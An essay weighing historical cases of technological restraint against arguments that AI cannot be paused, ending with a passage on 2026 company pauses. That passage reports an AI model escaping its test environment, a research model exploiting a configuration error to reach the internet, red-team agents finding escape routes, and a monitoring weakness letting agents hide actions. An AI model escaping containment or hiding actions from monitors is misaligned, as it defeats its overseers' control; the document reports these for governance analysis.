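Most of the entries date from after 1940. The main exceptions are the looms, sawmills and Japanese firearms on Maas's list and the dietary rules on AI Impacts' list. Earlier governments also restricted technologies, often to protect people's work. In 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned the ribbon loom, which let one person weave several ribbons at once, because it threatened other weavers' livelihoods. Saxony did not openly permit it until 1765. The loom worked and was profitable, but none of the three published lists includes it or any other technology held back mainly to save jobs.

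The lists also draw heavily on the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe. AI Impacts says that "some countries" resisted genetically modified organisms, and the best-known example is the European Union, whose people had plenty to eat. Zambia would be a more striking example, because it gave up far more than a European country does by declining to grow the same crop. In 2002, when millions of Zambians were short of food, the government refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. It worried about health and about losing exports to Europe if the maize spread to local farms.

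Military projects dominate Maas's list in particular, appearing in nine of his ten groups of deliberately dropped technologies. This probably makes restraint look easier than it would be for a commercial product. A weapon under development usually has one customer, and the work stops when that customer stops paying, but no single owner can end a product that many companies can sell to the public. Maas includes control by a single strong institution among the conditions that seem to have helped restraint in the past.

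Public records also cover government projects better than company ones. Because American officials must account for their spending, Spencer and colleagues could report that the missile-defence office had spent about $603 million on Starlab, an experiment in tracking missiles from space, before cancelling it. A company that drops a dangerous product seldom has to tell anyone, so the lists contain almost no decisions made inside companies. Government records are incomplete too. The technical results of the Excalibur tests are still secret, and Hecht thinks they may never be made public.

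Compilers can also miss good cases that are publicly documented. In October 1995 the Pentagon cancelled a clip-on laser weapon for rifles that could have blinded enemy troops. Human rights groups had protested it. The Army had already spent $23 million and planned to spend another $17 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Cancels Controversial Laser* (1995). That month, governments agreed on an international ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. The weapon was feasible, and the people it would have harmed were enemy soldiers, so the case fits AI Impacts' definition much better than Excalibur does. But the programme was small, and the ban still allows lasers that temporarily dazzle people or disable equipment, so the Army may not have given up much.

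Failed attempts at restraint are the most serious omission. Leaving them out makes success look more common and makes the successes harder to explain. For example, Grace and AI Impacts both include chemical weapons, but an 1899 international declaration against poison gas shells did not prevent gas warfare. Germany, which had accepted the declaration, released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and both sides were soon using gas. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. International agreements against gas existed during both wars, so they can't by themselves explain the difference. Historians often point to fear of retaliation, which was much stronger in the second war because each side knew the other was prepared.

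## Whether the lists show restraint to be common or rare

Writers who know much the same history disagree about how often people hold a technology back. Grace considers it commonplace. The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, believe that people can delay a sufficiently valuable technology but can't forgo it. Heninger's view is between these two. The three sides often mean different things by "technology" and by holding one back, so they disagree less about the past than they seem to.

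### The case that restraint is common

Grace also argues more broadly that the world "barely pursues any technologies", since people ignore nearly everything they could build. Most of those ideas are worthless, but she thinks minor obstacles often cause enormous delays even for valuable technologies that nobody opposes, as with penicillin. Slowing a technology on purpose may therefore be easier than expected.

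This is the best argument for her side, because it doesn't depend on any single entry. It also explains how fairly weak pressures, such as a funder's distaste or an ethics board's caution, could have the effects she describes. But it only concerns how fast technologies arrive. Penicillin was delayed but still arrived, and someone who thinks technology is inevitable can accept any number of such delays.

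Maas argues that any list of technologies held back will be too short, because some decisions left no public record and observers misread others. If nobody uses a technology today, historians may not suspect that it was an option.

Maas is probably right that historical records understate how often people held technologies back, because finished technologies usually leave more evidence than abandoned ones. Suppose people could have built 100 technologies that were both tempting and frightening, and they built 80 and held back 20. If historians know about all 80 but only ten of the other 20, they will calculate that people held back 11 per cent (ten out of 90), when the true share was 20 per cent.

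Finding the missing cases may not show that caution is a more common reason for restraint than it is among the known cases, though. He found genuine concern about risk, treaties or reputation in only a few of those. If the missing cases are similar, most of them are also projects that seemed unworkable, cost too much or lost a bureaucratic fight.

Secrecy can also hide failures of restraint, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, so some cases on a list may not be genuine.

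Maas compares these blind spots to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people can't find evidence in their own past of catastrophes that would have left nobody to find it. Applied literally to restraint, the idea weakens his argument, because it implies that history underrepresents the worst failures. If people had failed to hold back a technology that then killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it.

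### Technologies that could raise output tenfold

Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research institute Epoch AI, asked in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) whether AI that could replace human workers would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They counted growth as explosive if world output in a year was more than 30 per cent above its highest earlier level. One of the nine objections they considered was that governments would regulate AI tightly enough to prevent such growth.

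They found little history to test this objection against. They wrote that the record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold is "sparse because few, if any, such technologies have previously been developed". A sparse record does not show that people tried to hold such technologies back and failed. The closest comparisons they could find were the farming techniques of the Neolithic Revolution and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, such as the steam engine and the spinning jenny.

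Nobody knows whether anyone tried to stop the spread of farming. Britain did try to keep its industrial machinery from other countries by forbidding manufacturers to export it and skilled workers to emigrate. Erdil and Besiroglu report that from the 1780s to the 1840s people often smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and Parliament repealed it.

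The British case is weaker evidence against restraint than it looks, because Britain's own manufacturers used the machines as widely as they could and the government wanted to preserve their lead. The case shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from rivals who want it, but it provides little evidence about whether several countries could agree to do without one.

The bans may also have made some difference. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769, but Americans had no successful copy until 1790. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English mill, left the country without revealing his trade and rebuilt the machinery largely from memory. The bans may explain only a little of that delay, since the Americans had also fought a long war and had few trained mechanics. But a delay of twenty years would be useful to anyone who wanted time to make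 a technology safe.

Two revolutions are too few to support much confidence either way. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a small number of trials, gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials. If people failed to stop both revolutions, and the two count as fair trials, the estimated chance of stopping the next one is:

(0 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 25 per cent.

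The result comes mostly from the formula's starting assumption that every success rate is equally likely. Before any trials, the formula gives 50 per cent.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was "unlikely" to block explosive growth but did not rule that out. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even, and gave uncertainty about regulation as one reason not to be confident in that forecast.

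### The Mechanize essay

By 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu had founded Mechanize with Matthew Barnett, who had conceded in his exchange with Heninger that regulation might pause AI research for 50 years. The company's goal is to automate the whole economy, so its founders gain if investors and engineers think automation is inevitable. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

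As evidence, the founders point out that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same process for making aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones. The founders also argue that isolated societies arrive at similar technologies. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities with street grids, currency and tax officials.

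Simultaneous invention is good evidence that stopping one inventor achieves little. But nobody was trying to prevent inventions like the telephone, so they are poor evidence about what happens when people try to stop every inventor. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that scientific discoveries were usually made by several people independently and that those made only once needed a special explanation. But a study of discoveries would leave out any technology that every possible inventor decided against, just as the lists of restraint leave out most failures.

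#### How the founders treat the counterexamples

Barnett and colleagues accept that Americans nearly ended nuclear power, which appears on several of the lists, but say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power could do the same job for almost the same price. They think a better test is a technology that gives its owner a capability nothing else can provide.

They write that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". But they expect that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They therefore consider the world's success in preventing it weak evidence about technologies with large and immediate benefits.

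Both replies are reasonable. The ban on ozone-damaging gases and the restrictions on heritable gene editing are two of the best cases on the lists, but they share a weakness, which is that people had good substitutes for what they gave up.

#### The failures of control

The founders contrast these two cases with four failures of control: nuclear weapons, the printing press, British machinery and strong encryption. They say history is "replete" with such examples, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu had called the record sparse two years earlier. The two descriptions don't quite contradict each other, because Erdil and Besiroglu had considered technologies that could multiply output, while the founders included any that offer a unique capability. That gave the founders more cases, though most of the added ones resemble AI less closely.

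In the printing example, Catholic monarchs licensed printers and censored books, and Barnett and colleagues count this as a failure because Protestantism kept growing. But monarchs who licensed printers had already decided to allow presses, so the example doesn't show a ruler trying to forgo the technology. The Ottoman Empire is a closer comparison, since nobody there printed a book in Turkish until 1729, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians dispute whether the sultans had forbidden printing or few people had wanted it.

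Encryption, which scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them, is a clearer failure. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials unscramble private conversations. The founders say these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. But the government itself relied on strong encryption and was trying to limit others' access to it, much as Britain had done with its machines.

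The founders' strongest example of failed restraint is nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite serious efforts to prevent it. Maas counts them as evidence for restraint, because most of the countries that considered building them stopped.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology. This resolves most of their disagreement with Grace, whose list covers technologies that progress more slowly than they could.

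### Replies to the essay

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, wrote the longest reply, *Technocalvinism*. He compared the founders' view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. He objected that believing a technology is inevitable lets its makers avoid blame for building it. He has a commercial interest too, because his company is developing AI meant to help individuals stay economically useful.

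Drago accuses the founders of narrowing their claim. They begin by saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they become possible, but end by defending this only for technologies that offer an overwhelming advantage. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people left unbuilt did not offer a great enough advantage.

The charge is partly fair. The founders do say what kind of advantage they mean, a quick and overwhelming economic or military one, so in principle somebody could apply their test in advance. But the advantage of a technology that doesn't exist is very hard to measure. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter valued human cloning far more highly than the founders had, because it might produce millions of people as gifted as the mathematicians Alexander Grothendieck and John von Neumann. If so,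 the world has passed up something enormously valuable. Finding out would require cloning people and waiting about twenty years for them to grow up, and the founders could still say that the advantage was too slow to count.

Drago offers the wheel as evidence that societies do not always adopt a useful technology. The Aztecs had wheeled toys but no carts. He doubts that a lack of draft animals fully explains this, since people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. The llama argument is doubtful, since Inca roads often climbed the mountains by steps. In any case, nobody seems to have decided against wheeled transport, so this would be a case of neglect, like penicillin.

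Drago's other examples are of people speeding up a technology. Governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States paid for a Moon landing that no market would have produced. Drago adds that AI arrived early because Google published the design that current language models rely on and donors gave OpenAI money without expecting a return. These cases count against the founders' claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose. They don't show that anyone can stop a technology, and Drago mainly wants to change which kind of AI people build first.

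In the LessWrong post *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objected that the founders had ignored the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. Kulveit argued that a civilisation that could form intentions and carry them out could choose among technologies. Another forum member thought this was wishful thinking, because such a change might take 100 to 500 years and the problem with AI would arrive in 10 to 50.

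Several people who replied to Kulveit were more interested in the founders' use of history. One said that a good case for inevitability would examine technologies that people had decided not to make, then show why their reasons could not apply to AI. Another pointed out that the world has fewer nuclear weapons than during the Cold War. The total has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The smaller stockpile is evidence that countries can limit a weapon after building it, which is a weaker form of restraint than not building it.

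Silk was the best counterexample in the discussion. China kept silkworm farming from spreading west for several centuries, apparently by threatening to execute anyone who revealed the technique. The Byzantine Empire learned the secret in about the sixth century and then guarded its own monopoly in Europe for hundreds of years. Silk was very profitable, so foreigners had a strong incentive to steal the method.

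China tried to keep silk-making for itself, as Britain did with its machinery. If Britain's failure is evidence that people can't control a valuable technology, China's success is evidence that they sometimes can. The commenter admitted that controlling the spread of knowledge was a very different task in the ancient world.

Other commenters questioned whether it would matter much if the founders were right about inevitability. One thought that delaying superintelligence by one generation could be very useful, because the result may depend on how much people know when they build it. Another compared the situation to a car travelling at 60 miles per hour, which will stop eventually, but whose passengers would rather it stopped by braking than by hitting a wall.

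### Suleyman and the technologies that spread

In *The Coming Wave*, the book that prompted the survey of protests, Suleyman and Bhaskar draw on a much longer stretch of history than the other pessimists. They write that almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes to photography, becomes cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads widely. They think moratoriums are unlikely to work, because states and companies will not give up technologies of such strategic and commercial value on their own.

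How common restraint appears depends heavily on which technologies count as foundational. Suleyman's book is chiefly about general-purpose technologies, such as writing and electricity, and counts 24 of them before the present wave. Economists identify a general-purpose technology partly by how widely people use it, so a technology that people stopped early could not have become one of the 24. Because Suleyman mostly collected technologies that nobody stopped, their spread is little evidence of how often people stop a technology that might have joined them. The compilers of restraint, by contrast, collected technologies that people stopped.

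Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, sets a demanding standard for containment, which he defines as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. He stresses how quickly inventors lose that ability. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most customers wanted to play music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons.

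The last example also supports the other side. The makers of the gases had lost control of the technology, but governments later ended almost all production.

In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman responds to people who point out that governments already manage cars, planes and medicines. He agrees that regulation is essential but says it is not enough, because governments find new kinds of threat exceptionally difficult. Suleyman and Bhaskar still end the first chapter of their book by saying that containment "must be possible", and a later chapter sets out ten steps towards it.

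### Fourteen cases out of how many?

AI Impacts' main list has fourteen entries. Suppose that all of them are genuine, and that there have been 50 technologies dangerous enough for people to think seriously about stopping them. People would then have held back more than a quarter of them:

14 ÷ 50 = 28 per cent.

Now suppose that the right comparison is with 5,000 inventions of every kind, including zips and ballpoint pens:

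14 ÷ 5,000 = 0.28 per cent.

A person could call restraint fairly common based on the first figure and extremely rare based on the second, while judging every case the same way. Both figures use hypothetical denominators.

Heninger's position is compatible with both figures. He thinks most technologies never face a ban, so the share of all inventions that people hold back must be small. He also thinks bans on frightening technologies sometimes work, so the share of those held back must be larger. The second share matters more to someone deciding whether to attempt a ban, since the first includes thousands of inventions that nobody wanted to stop.

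The number of technologies held back is uncertain too. AI Impacts investigated only three of its fourteen entries. Those three would be 6 per cent of 50 technologies and 0.06 per cent of 5,000. But the list would have more than fourteen entries if AI Impacts had not grouped several kinds of weapon in one.

An objection to Grace's essay suggests another possible denominator. A reader who later reviewed the essay argued that technological progress has been the main cause of humanity's success, so people should start with a strong presumption against stopping almost any technology. The reader thought most of Grace's arguments were good, but thought a large part of all technological progress would be open to many complaints that had since become popular, such as that AI would take jobs, violate copyright or spread disinformation.

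This is mainly a claim about what people should do. Restraint could be common and usually a mistake, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about American regulation. Still, people have made similar complaints about many technologies that are now in everyday use. Of all the technologies that attracted such complaints, people probably held back only a small share.

#### Two biases in opposite directions

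The missing records that worry Maas make restraint look too rare, while the compilers' habit of collecting only successes makes it look too common. In the invented example of 100 technologies, poor records reduced the apparent share of restraint from 20 to 11 per cent for historians who counted everything they could find. A compiler who searched the same records only for restraint would find ten cases and none of the 80 failures, and readers of the list could not tell whether it left out 80 failures or eight.

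The lists leave out nearly all the failed attempts to stop a technology, which probably biases them more than the bad records that hide some cases of restraint. This omission is also easier to correct, because a failed ban usually leaves behind a law, a campaign and a technology that people went on using, whereas an unrecorded decision may be lost for good. A researcher could choose a country and a period, list every technology that people seriously tried to stop there, and report what happened to all of them.

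### Disagreements about facts and about what to compare

Much of the dispute comes from different views of which technologies are relevant and what it would mean to hold one back.

| Writer | Technologies that matter | What would count as holding one back |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | Valuable ones | Making progress drastically slower |
| Maas | Strategically promising ones | At least one actor withholding it indefinitely |
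| Heninger | Ones that frighten people | A pause lasting decades |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Ones that could raise output about tenfold | Preventing explosive growth for several decades |
| Barnett and colleagues | Ones with quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages | Forgoing it entirely |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar | Foundational ones | Being able to limit it and, if necessary, close it down |

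Grace and Heninger would count a fifty-year pause as successful restraint, while Barnett and colleagues would call it a delay. They could disagree about whether restraint had worked even if they all had the same information about the pause.

Everyone accepts that nine states have nuclear weapons and that many others gave up trying to get them. Maas counts the states that stopped, while the founders of Mechanize ask whether anyone built the weapon. More historical evidence could not settle which approach is better, because the choice depends on what a person fears. Maas's count is useful if a technology is dangerous only when many countries have it, but it offers little reassurance if a single owner could cause a catastrophe.

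Erdil and Besiroglu chose nuclear arms control over nuclear energy as their model for regulating AI, because they thought the incentives to adopt AI would be closer to the incentives to acquire nuclear weapons. Grace, Heninger and AI Impacts all treat nuclear energy as a relevant case.

Some of the disagreements are about facts. Historians could investigate how much the British laws delayed industry abroad, or how many weapons programmes governments dropped without announcing it. The value of human cloning is also a factual question, but nobody can ethically settle it by experiment.

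Another question is whether nuclear power had good substitutes. Barnett and colleagues say the alternatives were nearly as cheap. Heninger also counted climate damage and deaths from air pollution, which customers don't pay for on their electricity bills. Coal and gas could therefore be good substitutes for customers but poor ones for the country, in which case Heninger and the founders are both partly right.

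Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a timeline of all major inventions. Such a timeline could replace the made-up figure of 5,000 with a real denominator, which would help with the questions that counting can answer, but it would omit the technologies that nobody built.

Old forecasts avoid that problem because they were written before anyone knew what would be built. In 1967, for example, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Their list included some control of the weather, which is also on Maas's list, and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, which is also on AI Impacts'. A researcher could trace all hundred and count how many were built, how many proved impossible and how many were deliberately left alone.

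## How far the cases carry over to AI

Even a reliable figure for how often people hold technologies back would not show whether AI resembles the ones they held back. Maas, Korzekwa and Heninger each named features that seem to have made restraint easier in the past and asked whether AI has them. They wrote in 2022 and 2023, so some of their answers need updating.

The history of a technology can be useful even if the technology is a poor match for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found that several uses of the comparison don't depend on the two being alike. For example, a comparison can show that a nuclear policy worked only because of something AI lacks, which matters to anyone thinking of copying it.

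### Products, owners and public dislike

Maas thought actors found it easier to give up a technology that took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable along the way. The nuclear-powered aircraft fits this well, since fifteen years of work had produced nothing anyone could use. AI companies, by contrast, sell each generation of their models and use the revenue, and the investment it attracts, to build the next. A government that wanted to stop AI would therefore be interrupting a large business. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public in what UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) called a record debut.

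Maas's second condition was that a single strong institution controlled the technology. Kennedy could end the American aircraft programme with one message to Congress because the government was the only customer. Nobody has that position in AI, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies can all train advanced models. If one stops, the others can continue.

The third condition, public aversion, is partly present. In US surveys, more people say they are worried than excited about AI, but hundreds of millions of people use it. Italians could vote against reactors without giving up electricity, whereas a ban on chatbots would take away something people use every day. They would lose less from a ban on training more powerful models, because they could keep the systems they have.

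### Norms and visible facilities

Korzekwa, whose summary of the case studies now appears as AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, expected the power of social norms to carry over best to AI. He thought the world would be much safer if people viewed building AI in violation of regulations the way they view infecting trial participants without permission. But the norms in his medical and nuclear cases worked by making people obey rules, and an American company still needs no official approval to train a more powerful model. He also thought it would be hard to write a rule with the right boundaries for something as loosely defined as AI.

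The medical and nuclear regulators in Korzekwa's cases also had the advantage of not profiting from what they approved, so they had little reason to take risks. At present, the companies that profit from an AI model usually decide whether it is safe enough to build. Korzekwa suggested considering something like medical review boards for AI.

The taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was tiny. Korzekwa doubted in 2023 that a taboo could work for AI, because many people had built careers in the field, which has grown since.

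The comparison with AI holds only partly for facilities. An inspector can tell fairly early that somebody is building a nuclear power station. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but Korzekwa pointed out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

He also noted that the danger from older technologies mostly grew with the amount people built. Someone worried about nuclear waste, for example, will think two power stations about twice as bad as one. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restricting AI as successfully as nuclear power was restricted would not be enough.

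The benefit of stopping only some developers depends on how dangerous each system is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten developers each build a system with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, and stopping eight of the developers would reduce it to 19 per cent. If each system had a 90 per cent chance, stopping eight would only reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe from nearly 100 to 99 per cent. Korzekwa's point is therefore strongest for people who think any advanced system would probably be fatal.

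### Easy copying and scarce chips

Heninger's post for AI Impacts lists three reasons AI may be harder to restrain. Researchers can work on it remotely more easily than on other new technologies, anyone who has a finished system can send it as software, and simple economic models suggest that whoever adopts powerful AI will gain a great deal.

Heninger answered each of these objections. Governments can prosecute people based on where they live or work, and the United States interprets its jurisdiction broadly. It tried the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried although he had moved himself and his company to the Bahamas. But the Bahamas extradited him, which China would be unlikely to do with an AI researcher. Most proposed rules also apply to the hardware needed to train a system, so it matters less that the software is easy to send. Finally, Heninger argued that politicians can't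 be sure the promised wealth will arrive, because the promises sound like the hype for any other technology. This argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now that AI companies have large revenues.

Hardware is the best reason to think AI could be slowed. At several stages of chip production, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. Training a leading model also takes so much computing power that a government can track it. No single institution is in charge of AI, but governments could partly make up for that by controlling a few factories, which would restrict many developers.

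That condition still holds in 2026. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize) writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that relatively few large data centres contain the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. He also warns that smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places. The advantage mainly applies to training. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards.

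### Whether any listed industry lobbied as hard

A reader of the 2023 survey of protests objected that none of its cases involved companies willing to spend perhaps tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The reader also thought that policymakers had not seen any of those technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness, and that AI was more like railways in this respect. Before AI could become more like chlorofluorocarbons, in the reader's view, scientists would need to agree clearly that it threatened human survival.

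The researcher replied that companies were spending much less than the reader feared. Technology lobbying came to hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total, and the researcher thought the part about AI was similar to what biotechnology firms had spent. The figures in the exchange don't support that comparison. The biotechnology firms spent about $140 million over six years, or $23 million a year, while the reader cited $957 million for American technology lobbying in 2023, so the amounts would match only if about a fortieth of that lobbying concerned AI. The AI industry has also started paying for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a fund that investors and executives launched in 2025, began with more than $100 million.

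The researcher had a better reply in the German nuclear case. A 2010 law extending the lives of Germany's reactors was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, but the government reversed course the following year. Some of the companies sued for billions. So a government can deprive an industry of a very large sum against its will, although in Germany it took the Fukushima accident.

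AI companies also don't all want the same thing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation. A company may support a rule that it expects to meet more easily than its rivals. Some chemical companies similarly expected to profit from substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons. But supporting safety rules is different from accepting a ban on a company's main product, and no leading AI company has asked for such a ban.

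### Carlsmith's case for a pause of a few years

In March 2026 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks governments could probably hold back dangerous AI for a few years but doubts they could do so for decades.

Carlsmith first questions whether two rival countries must race, building on Grace's discussion of arms races. He imagines that a country which builds superintelligence while its rival holds back has a 50 per cent chance of causing human extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and if both go slowly, it is 10 per cent. To turn this into a choice, let extinction be worth 0, a world led by one's own country 1, and a world led by the rival *v*, with the outcome of going slowly halfway between the last two. If the rival holds back, the options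 are worth:

racing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

holding back: 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 = 0.45 + 0.45*v*

If the rival holds back, holding back is better as long as *v*, the value of a world led by the rival relative to one led by one's own country, is more than about 0.11. If the rival races, holding back is worth only 0.4*v*, so racing is better. Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do, and a government that assumes its rival will race may cause the race. A government will race regardless if it thinks losing is as bad as extinction or, as Carlsmith points out, if it doesn't believe in the danger.

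He also estimates when a delay would be worthwhile, given that safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1 per cent. Even assuming safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could achieve that reduction each year for at least a few years.

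#### Better algorithms

The main limit on a longer pause is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. Suppose the leading developer stops while a secret project continues with a tenth as much computing power. The project catches up once training has become ten times as efficient:

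log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months.

A project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need about four and a half years to catch up. This estimate is uncertain. Carlsmith quotes a range of 5 to 14 months for the time it takes the required computing power to halve, so a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need between 17 and 47 months. Peter Barnett cites other estimates, the fastest of which would let that project catch up in less than seven months.

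Progress might slow during a pause, as Heninger also expected, because money and talent would leave the field and researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But research is harder for governments to monitor than chip factories. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which went on for years because the treaty banning such weapons had no effective inspections. He thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was doing secret AI research would itself be frightening.

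#### Permission to continue

Carlsmith wants governments to allow each further step in AI development once developers can show that it is safe, rather than simply stop AI. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, as drug and aviation regulators do. This kind of inspection would be much harder between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing its methods. The leading country might have to give up its lead to make the system work.

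The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. In one of the works Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI pause that froze the United States ahead of China could meet the same objection.

Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power, for instance if one government or coalition used military superiority to enforce it. Democracies might also slow down and let authoritarian states overtake them. He still thinks people should work to make restraint possible, but not at the expense of AI safety research.

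### How governments could lose the option

In an August 2026 paper, Peter Barnett examines what would prevent governments from restraining AI later if they decided they had to. He starts from a plan in which states ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would weaken the limit, and inspect one another. He describes fifteen ways the plan could fail and judges how reversible each would be. They fall into four groups: losing control of hardware, the limit becoming ineffective, somebody creating a catastrophically dangerous model, and politics.

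| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China |
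| Possible | Cheating on chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; a lack of credible enforcement |

Company influence is in the last row, so on this view lobbying could delay restraint without ruling it out permanently, unless someone builds a dangerous model during the delay.

A finished model is hard to take back because it consists of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone, so Barnett thinks governments would need to prevent anyone from training such a model.

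In many of the listed cases, people had more time to act. Germany closed reactors that had run for decades, South Africa dismantled its bombs, and governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons after half a century of use. One commenter on the survey of protests made the same point and called the cancelled geoengineering tests the closest match, because people had refused before much testing. The researcher agreed that AI was like geoengineering in this respect but thought genetically modified crops might be the best comparison overall, because companies expected large profits from them and no disaster had come first.

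Barnett doesn't estimate how likely any of the fifteen developments is. He wants governments to act early because, he admits, nobody knows where the points of no return are. He recommends measures that wouldn't stop AI development: tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated, developing better monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and beginning talks between the United States and China. His precedent for inspections between enemies is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of their nuclear sites.

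### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work in 2026. These were decisions inside companies, which the lists almost entirely lack.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company halted | Some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, and its largest planned training run | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of training |
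| For how long | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning, and until 28 August for the large run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Stated reason | A model had escaped its test environment | A research model had gained limited internet access | To improve security and safety, without any incident |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Resumed? | Yes | Yes, on 1 October | Planned for January 2027 |

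Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during the August pause. In September OpenAI stopped again after a research model exploited a configuration error, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company then had AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. It described this work in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October.

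Outsiders had limited means of checking. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

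Anthropic's delay came after its chief executive argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to projects that included alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic kept its existing models on sale but, according to UNN, had also suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public.

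#### Measured against the lists' criteria

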